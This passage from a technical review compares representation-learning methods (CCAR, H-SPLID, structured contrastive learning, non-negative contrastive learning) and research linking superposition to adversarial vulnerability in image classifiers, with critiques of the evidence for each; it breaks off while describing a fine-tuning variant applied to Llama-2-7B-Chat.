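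There is some evidence that CCAR separates classes better than cross-entropy does. On CIFAR-100, the Fisher ratio, which divides the spread between class centres by the spread within classes, was 2.44 for CCAR and 0.77 for cross-entropy.

The proof also has a more basic limit, because it bounds changes to the embedding, not the image. If the encoder can stretch a small change by a factor of 100, altering the image by 0.035 could move the embedding by 3.5. The penalty applies only to training images and doesn't restrict this stretching, so an encoder could keep every ordinary picture of a cat inside the cat block and still activate the dog block when someone changes a few pixels.

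Random noise is a more favourable case than an attack, because an attacker can aim the whole change at one rival class. If noise spreads evenly over the embedding, only 1% of its squared length falls on average into any one of 100 blocks.

### Training with wrong labels

With 90% of the CIFAR-100 training labels wrong, CCAR reached 74.21% accuracy, compared with 52.74% for cross-entropy and 72.34% for cross-entropy combined with contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of altered copies of the same image. CCAR's accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points lower than with correct labels.

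The meaning of this result depends on which part of the network was trained on the wrong labels. In the clearest account, given in the appendix on alternative penalties, Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder for 200 epochs, then froze it and trained a linear classifier for 50 epochs at each noise level from 0% to 90%. By that account, the encoder learned from correct labels and only the final classifier was trained on wrong ones.

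Two other passages suggest that the encoders were trained on data that included wrong labels. One describes the models in the noise and attack tests as trained with 40% wrong labels. The other reports that the Fisher ratio of the cross-entropy network fell as label noise increased, which could not happen if its encoder had been trained only on correct labels.

The accuracies support the first account. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for methods designed to learn from wrong labels. With 90% label noise on CIFAR-100, their accuracies range from 31.5% to 68.0%, and the best method used an image encoder that other researchers had already trained without labels. Plain cross-entropy has no protection against wrong labels and seems very unlikely to reach 52.74% under the same conditions, so the encoders behind CCAR's main results almost certainly learned from correct labels.

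A linear classifier can then do well even when most training labels are wrong. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. With 90% noise, about 50 images of a class keep the right label, while the other 450 are spread over 99 wrong classes, about 4.5 each on average. If all 500 embeddings lie close together, the classifier can't fit each wrong label separately, so it predicts the most common label, which is the correct one. The result is evidence that CCAR produces compact classes, but it doesn't show that CCAR protects an encoder from learning wrong labels.

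If the encoder does learn from such labels, the penalty may even cause trouble, because the label decides which dimensions it suppresses. With 90% noise, the penalty would suppress an image's correct block 90% of the time and any given wrong block 99% of the time, so it would hardly favour the correct one. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) describes a similar failure in supervised contrastive learning, where wrong labels pull together images that look completely different.

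The comparison of penalties also casts doubt on the role of the blocks:

| Added to cross-entropy | Assigned blocks | Accuracy, correct labels (%) | Accuracy, 90% wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 74.46 | 52.74 |
| Contrastive learning | no | 75.65 | 72.34 |
| Cosine margin between classes | no | 74.73 | 72.75 |
| Projection onto a subspace for each class | not tied to single neurons | 75.65 | 72.89 |
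| Absolute activity outside the block | yes | 73.08 | 69.14 |
| Ratio of activity outside to inside the block | yes | 74.13 | 73.29 |
| Squared activity outside the block (CCAR) | yes | 75.69 | 74.21 |

The cosine margin doesn't assign dimensions to classes, but it achieves over 90% of CCAR's gain. Penalising absolute activity, which uses the same kind of blocks as CCAR, does worse than the cosine margin. On ImageNet-100, CCAR scored 79.98% with 90% wrong labels, and contrastive learning scored 79.50%. This difference is smaller than the reported variation between CCAR's runs. Non-negative contrastive learning, another method that encourages sparse embeddings, did worse than CCAR on both image sets.

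Samanta and colleagues attribute the robustness to the alignment of classes with particular neurons. But, as with MonoCon, a rotation could remove the alignment from the finished network without changing its accuracy. Alignment may still help during training. The closest test of this is the projection penalty, which matched CCAR almost exactly with correct labels and scored 1.3 points lower at 90% noise. This small gap may come from the difficulty of estimating each subspace from data.

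### Noise and attacks

The tests with altered images used ImageNet-100 and compared CCAR only with cross-entropy. CCAR was more accurate on images with random Gaussian noise and under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel once in the direction that should increase the error. It did about as well as cross-entropy against PGD with 20 steps.

The PGD result matters most for the claim about adversarial robustness. FGSM calculates its direction at the original image and takes one large step. If the error surface curves, that step can miss a harmful image nearby that PGD's smaller steps would find. When a network's advantage disappears under PGD, it is because FGSM missed harmful images that PGD found.

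Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that CCAR's geometry does not resist attacks that optimise repeatedly, such as PGD, although their summary describes it as naturally filtering "noise and adversarial perturbations". According to the appendix, PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the pixel range. Undefended networks usually fail almost completely at that strength, so CCAR could still show a modest benefit at smaller limits. Right angles between class directions should weaken attacks that use interference between features, but evidently not enough to stop PGD.

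Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found nearly the opposite pattern in an earlier paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*. They trained networks with different levels of class selectivity, which is how much more a neuron responds to one class than to the rest. Greater selectivity made networks more robust to both FGSM and PGD but more vulnerable to noise, blur and similar damage. On one image set, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on damaged images by up to 4%.

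Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network, while CCAR acts on one layer and lets several neurons share a class. Still, the conflicting results make it unlikely that tying neurons to classes always affects robustness in the same way.

### What a class block reveals

In a CCAR network, each neuron belongs to a known class. But a researcher who sees that the bicycle block is active learns little more than the classifier's prediction, that the image probably shows a bicycle. To explain the prediction, the researcher would have to know what the neurons inside the block represent.

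The penalty doesn't separate meanings inside a block. One neuron may respond to the front of a car and another to its side, but a single neuron may also mix several properties of cars. A perfect CCAR network also could not use one shared dimension for a property that two classes have in common, such as the redness of tomatoes and strawberries. It would have to represent redness separately in each block or leave it out. CCAR therefore separates classes, whereas the disentangled autoencoders aimed to separate factors such as colour and shape.

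Samanta and colleagues tested interpretability mainly with a class consistency rate. For each neuron, they found the ten images that activated it most and calculated the share that belonged to the neuron's assigned class. CCAR scored higher than cross-entropy. This confirms that neurons specialise as intended, but the penalty trains them to do so. Neurons in an ordinary network also have no assigned class, so the comparison depends on how classes are chosen for them.

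The researchers also inspected the images that most activated individual neurons. Some neurons in vehicle blocks responded to wheels or metallic textures, while many neurons in the ordinary network responded to unrelated classes. These examples suggest that some neurons have recognisable meanings. Asking volunteers to predict a neuron's response to new images would test this more directly.

### H-SPLID: relevant and irrelevant dimensions

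Imposed groups don't have to correspond to classes. *H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides an embedding into two parts, a salient one for information that helps classification and a non-salient one for everything else, such as the background. The number of classes therefore doesn't limit this scheme the way it limits CCAR.

H-SPLID learns which dimensions are salient and which are not. It gives each dimension a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the dimension varies little within classes compared with its total variation. After training, dimensions with weights above 0.5 form the salient part, and the classifier uses only those. Two terms in the loss pull the salient values towards their class mean and the non-salient values towards the overall mean.

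Two more terms use the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. One reduces the dependence between the image and the salient part, so that this part keeps only the information needed for classification. The other removes information about the label from the non-salient part. No term directly makes the two parts independent of each other, so the method doesn't guarantee two blocks in a correlation matrix.

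Miklautz and colleagues present a theorem that, unlike CCAR's margin, concerns changes to the input. For input changes of length at most *r*, it bounds the average change in the network's output by a quantity proportional to

r × √s × (LR + ‖f(0)‖) × HSIC(image, salient part)

plus a remainder that becomes negligible for small *r*. Here *s* is the number of salient dimensions, L is the most the encoder can stretch a change, R is the maximum length of an input, and f(0) is the embedding of an all-zero input. Reducing 512 dimensions to 14 would cut the factor √s to about a sixth of its value. The formula also includes the encoder's sensitivity, which CCAR's margin leaves out.

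However, the published proof has a gap. It bounds the average gradient of the output, then treats this as a bound on the average size of the gradient, which can be much larger. For example, if an output rises with slope 100 for half of the inputs and falls with slope 100 for the other half, the average slope is zero but the average size of the slope is 100. The theorem explains the method's design, but evidence for the method's robustness has to come from the experiments.

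In the simplest experiment, the network saw two handwritten digits side by side and had to name the left one. The researchers then used PGD to make very large changes to the right digit. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 31.8% with cross-entropy, but only from 97.1% to 87.5% with H-SPLID. Predictions from the non-salient part alone were right 8.6% of the time, about as often as guessing. This directly tests what a group of dimensions contains, which a heat map can't do.

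A harder test used photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras. The attacks were PGD with ten steps and AutoAttack, a stronger collection of methods. They changed either the background or the whole image:

| Attack (largest change per pixel) | Cross-entropy (%) | Best other method (%) | H-SPLID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| PGD, background (3/255) | 34.4 | 43.0 | 57.5 |
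| PGD, whole image (2/255) | 34.2 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| AutoAttack, background (3/255) | 26.4 | 38.8 | 52.6 |
| AutoAttack, whole image (2/255) | 20.9 | 29.5 | 48.8 |

This is much stronger evidence of adversarial robustness than there is for CCAR, although the permitted changes were smaller than the 8/255 in CCAR's test. However, a method that encourages sparse activations did better than H-SPLID when PGD could make large changes to a single square of the background.

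The gains also depended on careful tuning. The best version kept 14 of 512 dimensions. Reducing the weight of one loss term from 0.2 to 0.05 left 108 salient dimensions and lowered accuracy under the background attack from 57% to 41%. The researchers trained the models without attacks but used PGD attacks on validation images to choose the settings for every method.

Under the background attack, accuracy was 34% with cross-entropy alone. Adding the two terms that pull values towards means raised it to 44%, adding the two HSIC terms instead raised it to 43%, and adding all four raised it to 57%. But all these versions kept the learned division into two parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that division. The HSIC term that limits dependence on the image may make the encoder less sensitive whether or not the dimensions fall into groups.

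H-SPLID also improved accuracy on images that were not designed to fool the network. On photographs of skin lesions with simulated snow over the surrounding skin, its accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 62.9% for cross-entropy. On ImageNet photographs with the objects moved onto random backgrounds, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 51.2%. The method needs training images that show each class in varied settings. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, the method cannot identify the grass as irrelevant.

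### Structured contrastive learning: stable and changing dimensions

*Structured Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Latent Representations* (Shen, Tu and Shi, 2025) divides dimensions into three groups by how they should respond to a particular change, such as rotating a motion sensor. Invariant dimensions should stay the same, variant ones should change, and free ones are unconstrained. The designer fixes the size of each group in advance.

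Training uses an input, a transformed copy of it and an unrelated input. The added loss is

D(inv, copy) / ([1 + β × D(var, copy)] × D(inv, unrelated))

Each D is 1 minus the cosine between the original's embedding and the other embedding, using only the invariant or the variant dimensions. If the invariant distances are 0.1 to the copy and 1 to the unrelated input, and β is 1, the loss is 0.1 when the variant dimensions don't change and 0.05 when their distance is 1. The loss therefore rewards any change in the variant dimensions, whether or not they record the angle of rotation or anything else a person could read from them.

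The first experiment used heart recordings shifted in time. The similarity between the embeddings of a recording and its shifted copy rose from 0.25 to 0.91. But Shen and colleagues treated all 256 dimensions as invariant, so the experiment did not test whether dividing them helps.

The second experiment did use groups. A network had to recognise six activities, such as walking, from a phone's motion sensor, even after random rotations. Its embedding had 128 dimensions, 32 of them invariant in the two contrastive versions:

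| Training | Accuracy (%) | Same answer after rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.64 | 64.97 |
| With rotated examples | 84.03 | 94.57 |
| Contrastive, invariant and free parts | 84.90 | 95.11 |
| Contrastive, invariant and variant parts | 86.65 | 95.38 |

Most of the improvement came from showing the network rotated examples. The variant part added 1.75 points of accuracy over the version with free dimensions, but hardly changed how often the answer stayed the same. In a separate comparison of group sizes, accuracy under combined rotations was 87.69% with 32 invariant dimensions and 87.14% with none. Dividing the dimensions therefore added about half a point, which could be due to chance, since the table doesn't include variation between runs.

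Shen and colleagues call the result a "glass box", but their evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps in which the activities form clearer clusters. These maps show that the network separates activities, but they don't show that the groups of dimensions have the intended meanings. Researchers could test those meanings by training a linear probe on each group to predict the sensor's rotation. If the groups work as designed, rotation should be predictable from the variant dimensions but not from the invariant ones.

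## Overlapping features and adversarial attacks

CCAR places class directions at right angles, yet it resisted PGD no better than ordinary training. The most detailed argument that such separation should help comes from research on superposition. In this account, an attacker makes many tiny changes to an input, and their effects add up because feature directions overlap. The argument concerns the cosines between feature directions, not the correlations between dimensions. Blocks in an embedding's correlation matrix, however sharp, are neither necessary nor sufficient for its features to be at right angles.

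### How small changes add up

Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in 2022, using small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Without superposition, the reading of the first feature depends on the inputs with the weights

(1, 0, 0, 0, …)

With superposition, the weights look more like

(1, ε, −ε, ε, …)

where ε is a small overlap. Suppose a feature overlaps with 900 others by 0.1 or −0.1 each, and an attacker may change the input by a total length of 1. The most effective attack changes every input in proportion to its weight. The feature's own input then rises by only 0.32, and each of the others changes by 0.03. But the reading rises by 3.2, and about 2.8 of that comes from the other features. Without any overlap, the attacker could raise it by at most 1.

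Ordinary inputs rarely cause this problem, because few features are active at once and a network can filter out weak interference by subtracting a small constant from each reading before the non-linear step. An attacker defeats this filter by giving all the contributions the same sign.

Elhage's team allowed attacks of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks directly from the weights, because attacks that follow the gradient often failed on very sparse inputs. They also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks as large as 80% of the input length. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice,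 since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

### Superposition and adversarial training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. Their small networks stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data of differing sparsity, with each feature present in between 10% and 100% of inputs. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable. With attacks like those Elhage's team used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

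Under a stronger, gradient-based attack, vulnerability dipped at one point along this trend, when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Each pair is a tiny block, because each feature overlaps only with its partner. The overlap is negative, so the non-linear step can remove the false reading. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of overlaps matters as well as their amount, but they did not test larger blocks.

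In the other direction, they trained networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary networks. In the pair they compared most closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one. Both networks learned from the same kind of data, which helps rule out data sparsity as the whole explanation.

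Elimadi (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* and found that adversarially trained networks drop more features. A further test used artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which were 30 times smaller. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, although ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. This is not very surprising, because the permitted attack was several times as large as a typical weak feature, so the network could hardly have protected those features. Still, the result suggests that these networks became more robust by storing fewer features, not by sorting the same features into separate groups.

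The evidence from full-sized networks is indirect, because researchers can't control superposition in them or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the embeddings of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the SAEs rebuilt the embeddings of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since SAEs are less accurate when many features overlap.

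They also compared clean and attacked images. In the last of the four stages they examined, clean images activated 126 entries on average, images altered by PGD activated 351, and images altered by the weaker FGSM attack activated only 128. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that disturbs many interfering features at once, though an SAE may also need extra entries to describe any unusual embedding. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that reconstruction error may reflect things other than the number of features and their interference. For example, an embedding with a lower effective dimension may be easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap.

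A different measure gives less consistent results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated how evenly activity spreads over an SAE's entries. If eight entries share the activity equally, the network has eight effective features, and if a few entries dominate, it has fewer. Adversarial training raised this number by up to 100% on tasks with two classes but reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them.

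After adversarial training, the early layers of a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness does not always require less superposition. Their count depends on the quality of the SAE and does not measure the angles between features, so it cannot show whether the additional features interfere harmfully. But it suggests that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features a network stores, although it did in the small networks.

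### The best attack on a linear network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the need to discover features by studying the directions that a classifier uses for its classes. They could read these directly from the weights. Their simplest network compresses an input *x* into an embedding *h*, then gives each class *c* a score:

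h = Ex and z_c = w_c · h

Here *E* is a table of weights, and w_c is the direction of class *c* in the embedding space. Let vᵢ be column *i* of *E*, which is the direction in which input *i* moves the embedding. An attacker who wants the network to choose class *b* instead of class *a* must raise the lead of *b* over *a*. If the attacker changes each input by δᵢ, the lead rises by

Σ δᵢ × vᵢ · (w_b − w_a)

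This is the inner product of the list of changes with another list, whose entries are the numbers vᵢ · (w_b − w_a). For changes of a given total length, an inner product is largest when both lists point in the same direction. The best attack is therefore

δᵢ proportional to vᵢ · (w_b − w_a)

An attacker can use an input unrelated to either class, as long as it pushes the embedding towards *b* and away from *a*.

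Take three classes in two dimensions, with one input for each class that measures the evidence for it. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence. In an example from Stevinson and colleagues, the directions are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

and each input moves the embedding along its own class direction. Class 3 overlaps with class 1 by 0.71 and with class 2 by −0.71. To turn class 2 into class 1, the attacker should change the three inputs in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the true class nor the target. With the evidence below, an attack of length 0.2 is enough:

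| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Score before | 0.37 | 0.73 | −0.25 |
| Change in evidence | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Evidence after | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Score after | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

Class 2 still has by far the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 1. If each class had its own dimension, the scores would equal the evidence and the network would still correctly predict class 2.

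If the direction of class 3 is changed to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the other two, it overlaps equally with both. Changing the evidence for class 3 then no longer affects which of the other two scores higher, so the same attack fails. Both arrangements span the same two dimensions. Knowing the effective dimension is therefore not enough to work out which inputs an attacker should change or which classes are easy to confuse.

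Rotating the embedding does not affect the attack, because applying the same rotation to every vᵢ and every w_c preserves all the inner products, and so the best change to each input stays the same. In this model, robustness therefore does not depend on whether blocks line up with single neurons.

### Tests on artificial data

Stevinson's team trained such networks on artificial data and attacked them with PGD. The cosine similarity between PGD's changes and the calculated best attack was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random changes, it was about zero. Close agreement was likely from the start, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores is exactly the calculated direction.

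Attacks that don't calculate gradients provide a more independent test. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes produced a perturbation with a cosine similarity of 0.79 to the predicted direction. For one that makes random changes and keeps the useful ones, the similarity was 0.55. The agreement is weaker but still far above chance.

The same account explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Networks that arrange their classes the same way have the same best attacks, and correlations in the data influence the arrangement. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when the evidence came in pairs that tended to appear together. In the strongest condition,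 the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often had evidence at the same time. The networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they gave the classes orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which class had the most evidence. A network with orthogonal directions solves this task almost perfectly, so a change that alters its answer normally alters the correct answer too. Recognising photographs is different because no simple sum of the pixels gives the correct class, and a network with plenty of dimensions can still rely on misleading details.

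Stevinson's team also varied the number of classes and dimensions separately. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct under an attack of length 0.2:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Moving right along a row increases the overlap but also adds classes, which could by itself make the task harder. Comparing networks with similar numbers of classes avoids most of this problem. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, so crowding had a large effect in these networks.

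### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson's team next experimented with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. The team inserted a bottleneck, a layer with only a few dimensions, just before the class scores. They trained these networks on several image sets, including CIFAR-10, and attacked them with PGD.

Suppose PGD turns a truck into a car. The directions of the classes predict which other scores should change as a side effect. For each class *c*, the prediction is

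w_c · (w_car − w_truck)

The researchers compared this with a gradient-based estimate of how the actual pixel changes affected each class's score. They calculated the correlation without the truck and car classes, whose scores must change for the attack to work. In one example, the attack also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

| CIFAR-10 bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
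|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual pattern | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 57.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| Accuracy on damaged images (%) | 50.2 | 66.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |

The correlation falls from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other kinds of image network show the same trend.

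Part of the trend follows from the number of dimensions. If the class directions are evenly spread and the embedding moves in a random direction that favours the target class over the true one, the expected correlation is roughly 0.6 in two dimensions and 0.3 in ten. The 0.89 measured in the narrow networks is well above this, so the overlaps help to predict the pattern of an attack in those networks, but they predict very little with ten dimensions.

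The correlation describes the structure of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8% as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy on clean images and on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose together. Stevinson's team take this as evidence that the vulnerability is not simply a loss of capacity. The small gain under attack is also evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause of vulnerability in the wider networks. In the ideal arrangement of ten classes, a regular simplex, any two directions overlap by −0.11. The mean size of the overlaps in the widest network was 0.12, so its classes were about as well separated as they could be, yet PGD still fooled it on most images. CCAR's result against PGD fits this pattern.

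The experiment measured only the directions of the ten final classes, but the network must also represent edges, textures and object parts in earlier layers. An attacker could exploit interference from overlaps among those features even if the final classes were perfectly separate. Testing this would require finding the earlier features, and Stevinson's team has only preliminary results from using SAEs to do so.

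Networks can also become crowded without a deliberate bottleneck. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, the team trained transformers with 384-dimensional embeddings and varied weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension, here the number of principal components that hold 95% of the variance:

| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
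|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual pattern | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlation rose most sharply as the effective dimension fell from 10 to 9. A regular simplex of ten classes needs nine dimensions, so this is about where the space becomes too small to keep all the classes equally far apart. Stevinson's team warn that ordinary weight decay may therefore make models vulnerable by accident. The correlations make this plausible, but they don't show that stronger weight decay made attacks more successful. In the bottleneck experiment, the correlation changed greatly while accuracy under attack barely moved, which is a reason for caution.

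Stevinson's team say that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a large network that may not be overlap. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks. Shi and colleagues review both studies and the conflicting results of Bereska's team. They conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that the importance of this link in ordinary deep networks is unresolved. Overlap can also be useful, since interference between correlated features can help a network reconstruct them.

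### What blocks do to the overlap

Dividing features into orthogonal blocks limits which inputs an attacker can use. Stevinson's team tested this for a single class by keeping its direction orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, but they still worked because the other classes still overlapped with each other.

Nor do blocks reduce the total amount of overlap. For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, Shi's survey gives the lower limit

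sum of squared overlaps ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum counts each pair twice. For ten directions in four dimensions, the minimum is 15. Two pentagons in planes at right angles reach exactly this minimum, with 7.5 in each block. An arrangement without blocks can reach it too, and can keep every positive overlap at or below 0.17, whereas neighbours in a pentagon overlap by 0.31. Putting the features in blocks has therefore moved the overlap inside the blocks and brought the closest pairs nearer together.

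When an arrangement reaches the minimum and each input moves the embedding along its own feature direction, the best attack of length *r* raises the lead of *b* over *a* by

r × √(d/m) × ‖w_b − w_a‖

Blocks don't change the first two factors. Lowering √(d/m) requires more dimensions or fewer features. CCAR uses at least one dimension for each class, and Elimadi's adversarially trained networks dropped features.

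### Compactness against orthogonality

These limits suggest that a compact embedding and orthogonal classes are competing goals, though none of the studies tested this directly. MonoCon's embedding of CIFAR-100 has an effective dimension of about 14, and Gokhale treats this compactness and the blocks as parts of the same robust design. Samanta and colleagues base CCAR's robustness on a separate, orthogonal block for each class. But 100 directions can't all be orthogonal in 14 dimensions, so the typical overlap between classes has to be at least 0.24. An ideal CCAR embedding of 100 equally common classes has no such overlap, but its effective dimension is about 99.

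A compact embedding can still have orthogonal blocks if several classes share each block. Fourteen dimensions could form seven planes at right angles to each other, with 14 or 15 classes in each. If the directions in a plane were evenly spaced, neighbouring classes would be about 25 degrees apart, with an overlap of about 0.9. An attacker would struggle to use features from another plane to confuse two neighbours, but would have little need for them because the neighbours are already close.

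The inference has a gap because effective dimension ignores directions with little variance. MonoCon's 14 components account for 99% of the variance, but the remaining 1% is spread over hundreds of dimensions that could help separate the classes. A nearest-neighbour search gives these small differences little weight, but a trained classifier could amplify them, along with any changes an attacker makes in the same directions.

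## Features with a single meaning and noisy data

If every feature had a dimension to itself, no feature could interfere with another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Beyond Interpretability* whether embeddings closer to this ideal are more robust to noisy data. They call a dimension monosemantic if it responds to one meaning and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Their hypothesis differs from the claim about blocks, because a perfectly monosemantic embedding needs no groups of correlated dimensions.

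Their ordinary features came from contrastive learning without labels, which trains a network to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. They obtained monosemantic features in two ways. The first, proposed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024), trains the network in the same way but sets every negative output to zero. The second trains an SAE on the outputs of the finished ordinary network and uses the SAE's 2,048 entries as a new embedding, with all but the 256 largest set to zero.

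### Why non-negative outputs prevent rotation

The ordinary contrastive loss depends only on inner products, so rotating the embeddings doesn't change it. Suppose two kinds of image have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second embedding now has a negative value, which the non-negative version forbids.

The constraint works only if some embeddings lie exactly on the axes. If every embedding lay between 30 and 60 degrees from the first axis, a rotation of up to 30 degrees would keep all the values non-negative. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the images belong to hidden classes, such as dog breeds, and that each class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. In the ideal solution, that image activates only the dimension for its class.

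A rotation moves the image on axis *c* to row *c* of the rotation matrix, so no row can contain a negative number. The rows must also be perpendicular, and two non-negative rows are perpendicular only if they have no non-zero column in common. Because the matrix is square, each row can then have just one non-zero entry, so the "rotation" can only reorder the dimensions.

The constraint also makes the embedding sparse. The loss pushes the inner product of two unrelated images towards zero, and the terms in that sum can't cancel because none are negative, so unrelated images have to activate different dimensions. In the trained networks, about 90% of the dimensions were zero for any one image. A matrix of cosines between 20 dimensions was also closer to diagonal than with ordinary contrastive learning. Non-negative outputs tend to separate under this loss, unlike the outputs in MonoCon, which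 tend to correlate because of its non-negative weights.

However, the separate dimensions did not correspond to separate factors. On dSprites, the dataset of simple drawings with known factors, the mutual information gap was 0.065 with the constraint and 0.037 without it, both close to zero.

### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. As in CCAR's main results, the encoder did not learn from the wrong labels, so the test concerns only the classifier. The table shows accuracy in percent on correctly labelled test images:

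| Images | Features | 0% wrong | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 66.8 | 63.1 | 56.4 | 48.9 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | SAE | 66.2 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 54.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | Non-negative | 66.7 | 65.4 | 62.3 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 54.5 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 45.0 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAE | 54.4 | 53.9 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-negative | 52.8 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 | 44.9 |

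On ImageNet-100, the three kinds of feature have almost equal accuracy with clean labels, but differ by up to 13.7 points when 90% of the labels are wrong. The results don't include variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the non-negative features rose by 1.1 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, so differences of about a point probably mean little, but the gaps at 90% are much larger.

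To find out why, the researchers examined a classifier trained on ordinary features with 90% wrong labels. The dimension weighted most heavily for boathouses, the class it recognised best, responded only to images of boathouses. The dimension weighted most heavily for jeans, the class it recognised worst, responded to a mixture of classes. This fits their explanation, but boathouses may look more alike than jeans do, which would make the class easier to learn and its dimension more consistent.

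### Noisy images, few examples and language models

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers on clean data and then added random noise to the test images. Both kinds of monosemantic feature gave higher accuracy than ordinary features, and the advantage grew with the noise. Both kinds also did better on sketches and images with altered textures. Wang and colleagues had measured smaller gains there for non-negative features. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 28.0% on sketches and from 19.6% to 21.2% on altered textures.

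The next experiments trained the encoder as well, with and without the non-negative constraint on the embedding. With only 10% of the ImageNet-100 training images, the constraint raised test accuracy by 3.9 points while lowering training accuracy, which suggests less memorisation. With wrong labels, it raised accuracy by up to 11.9 points. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the frozen-encoder test, because here the encoder learned from the wrong labels.

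The last experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model that its developers had trained to avoid harmful answers. Standard low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves a layer's weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two small tables, *A* and *B*. The researchers' version, MonoLoRA, sets negative numbers to zero at each step, written here as σ:

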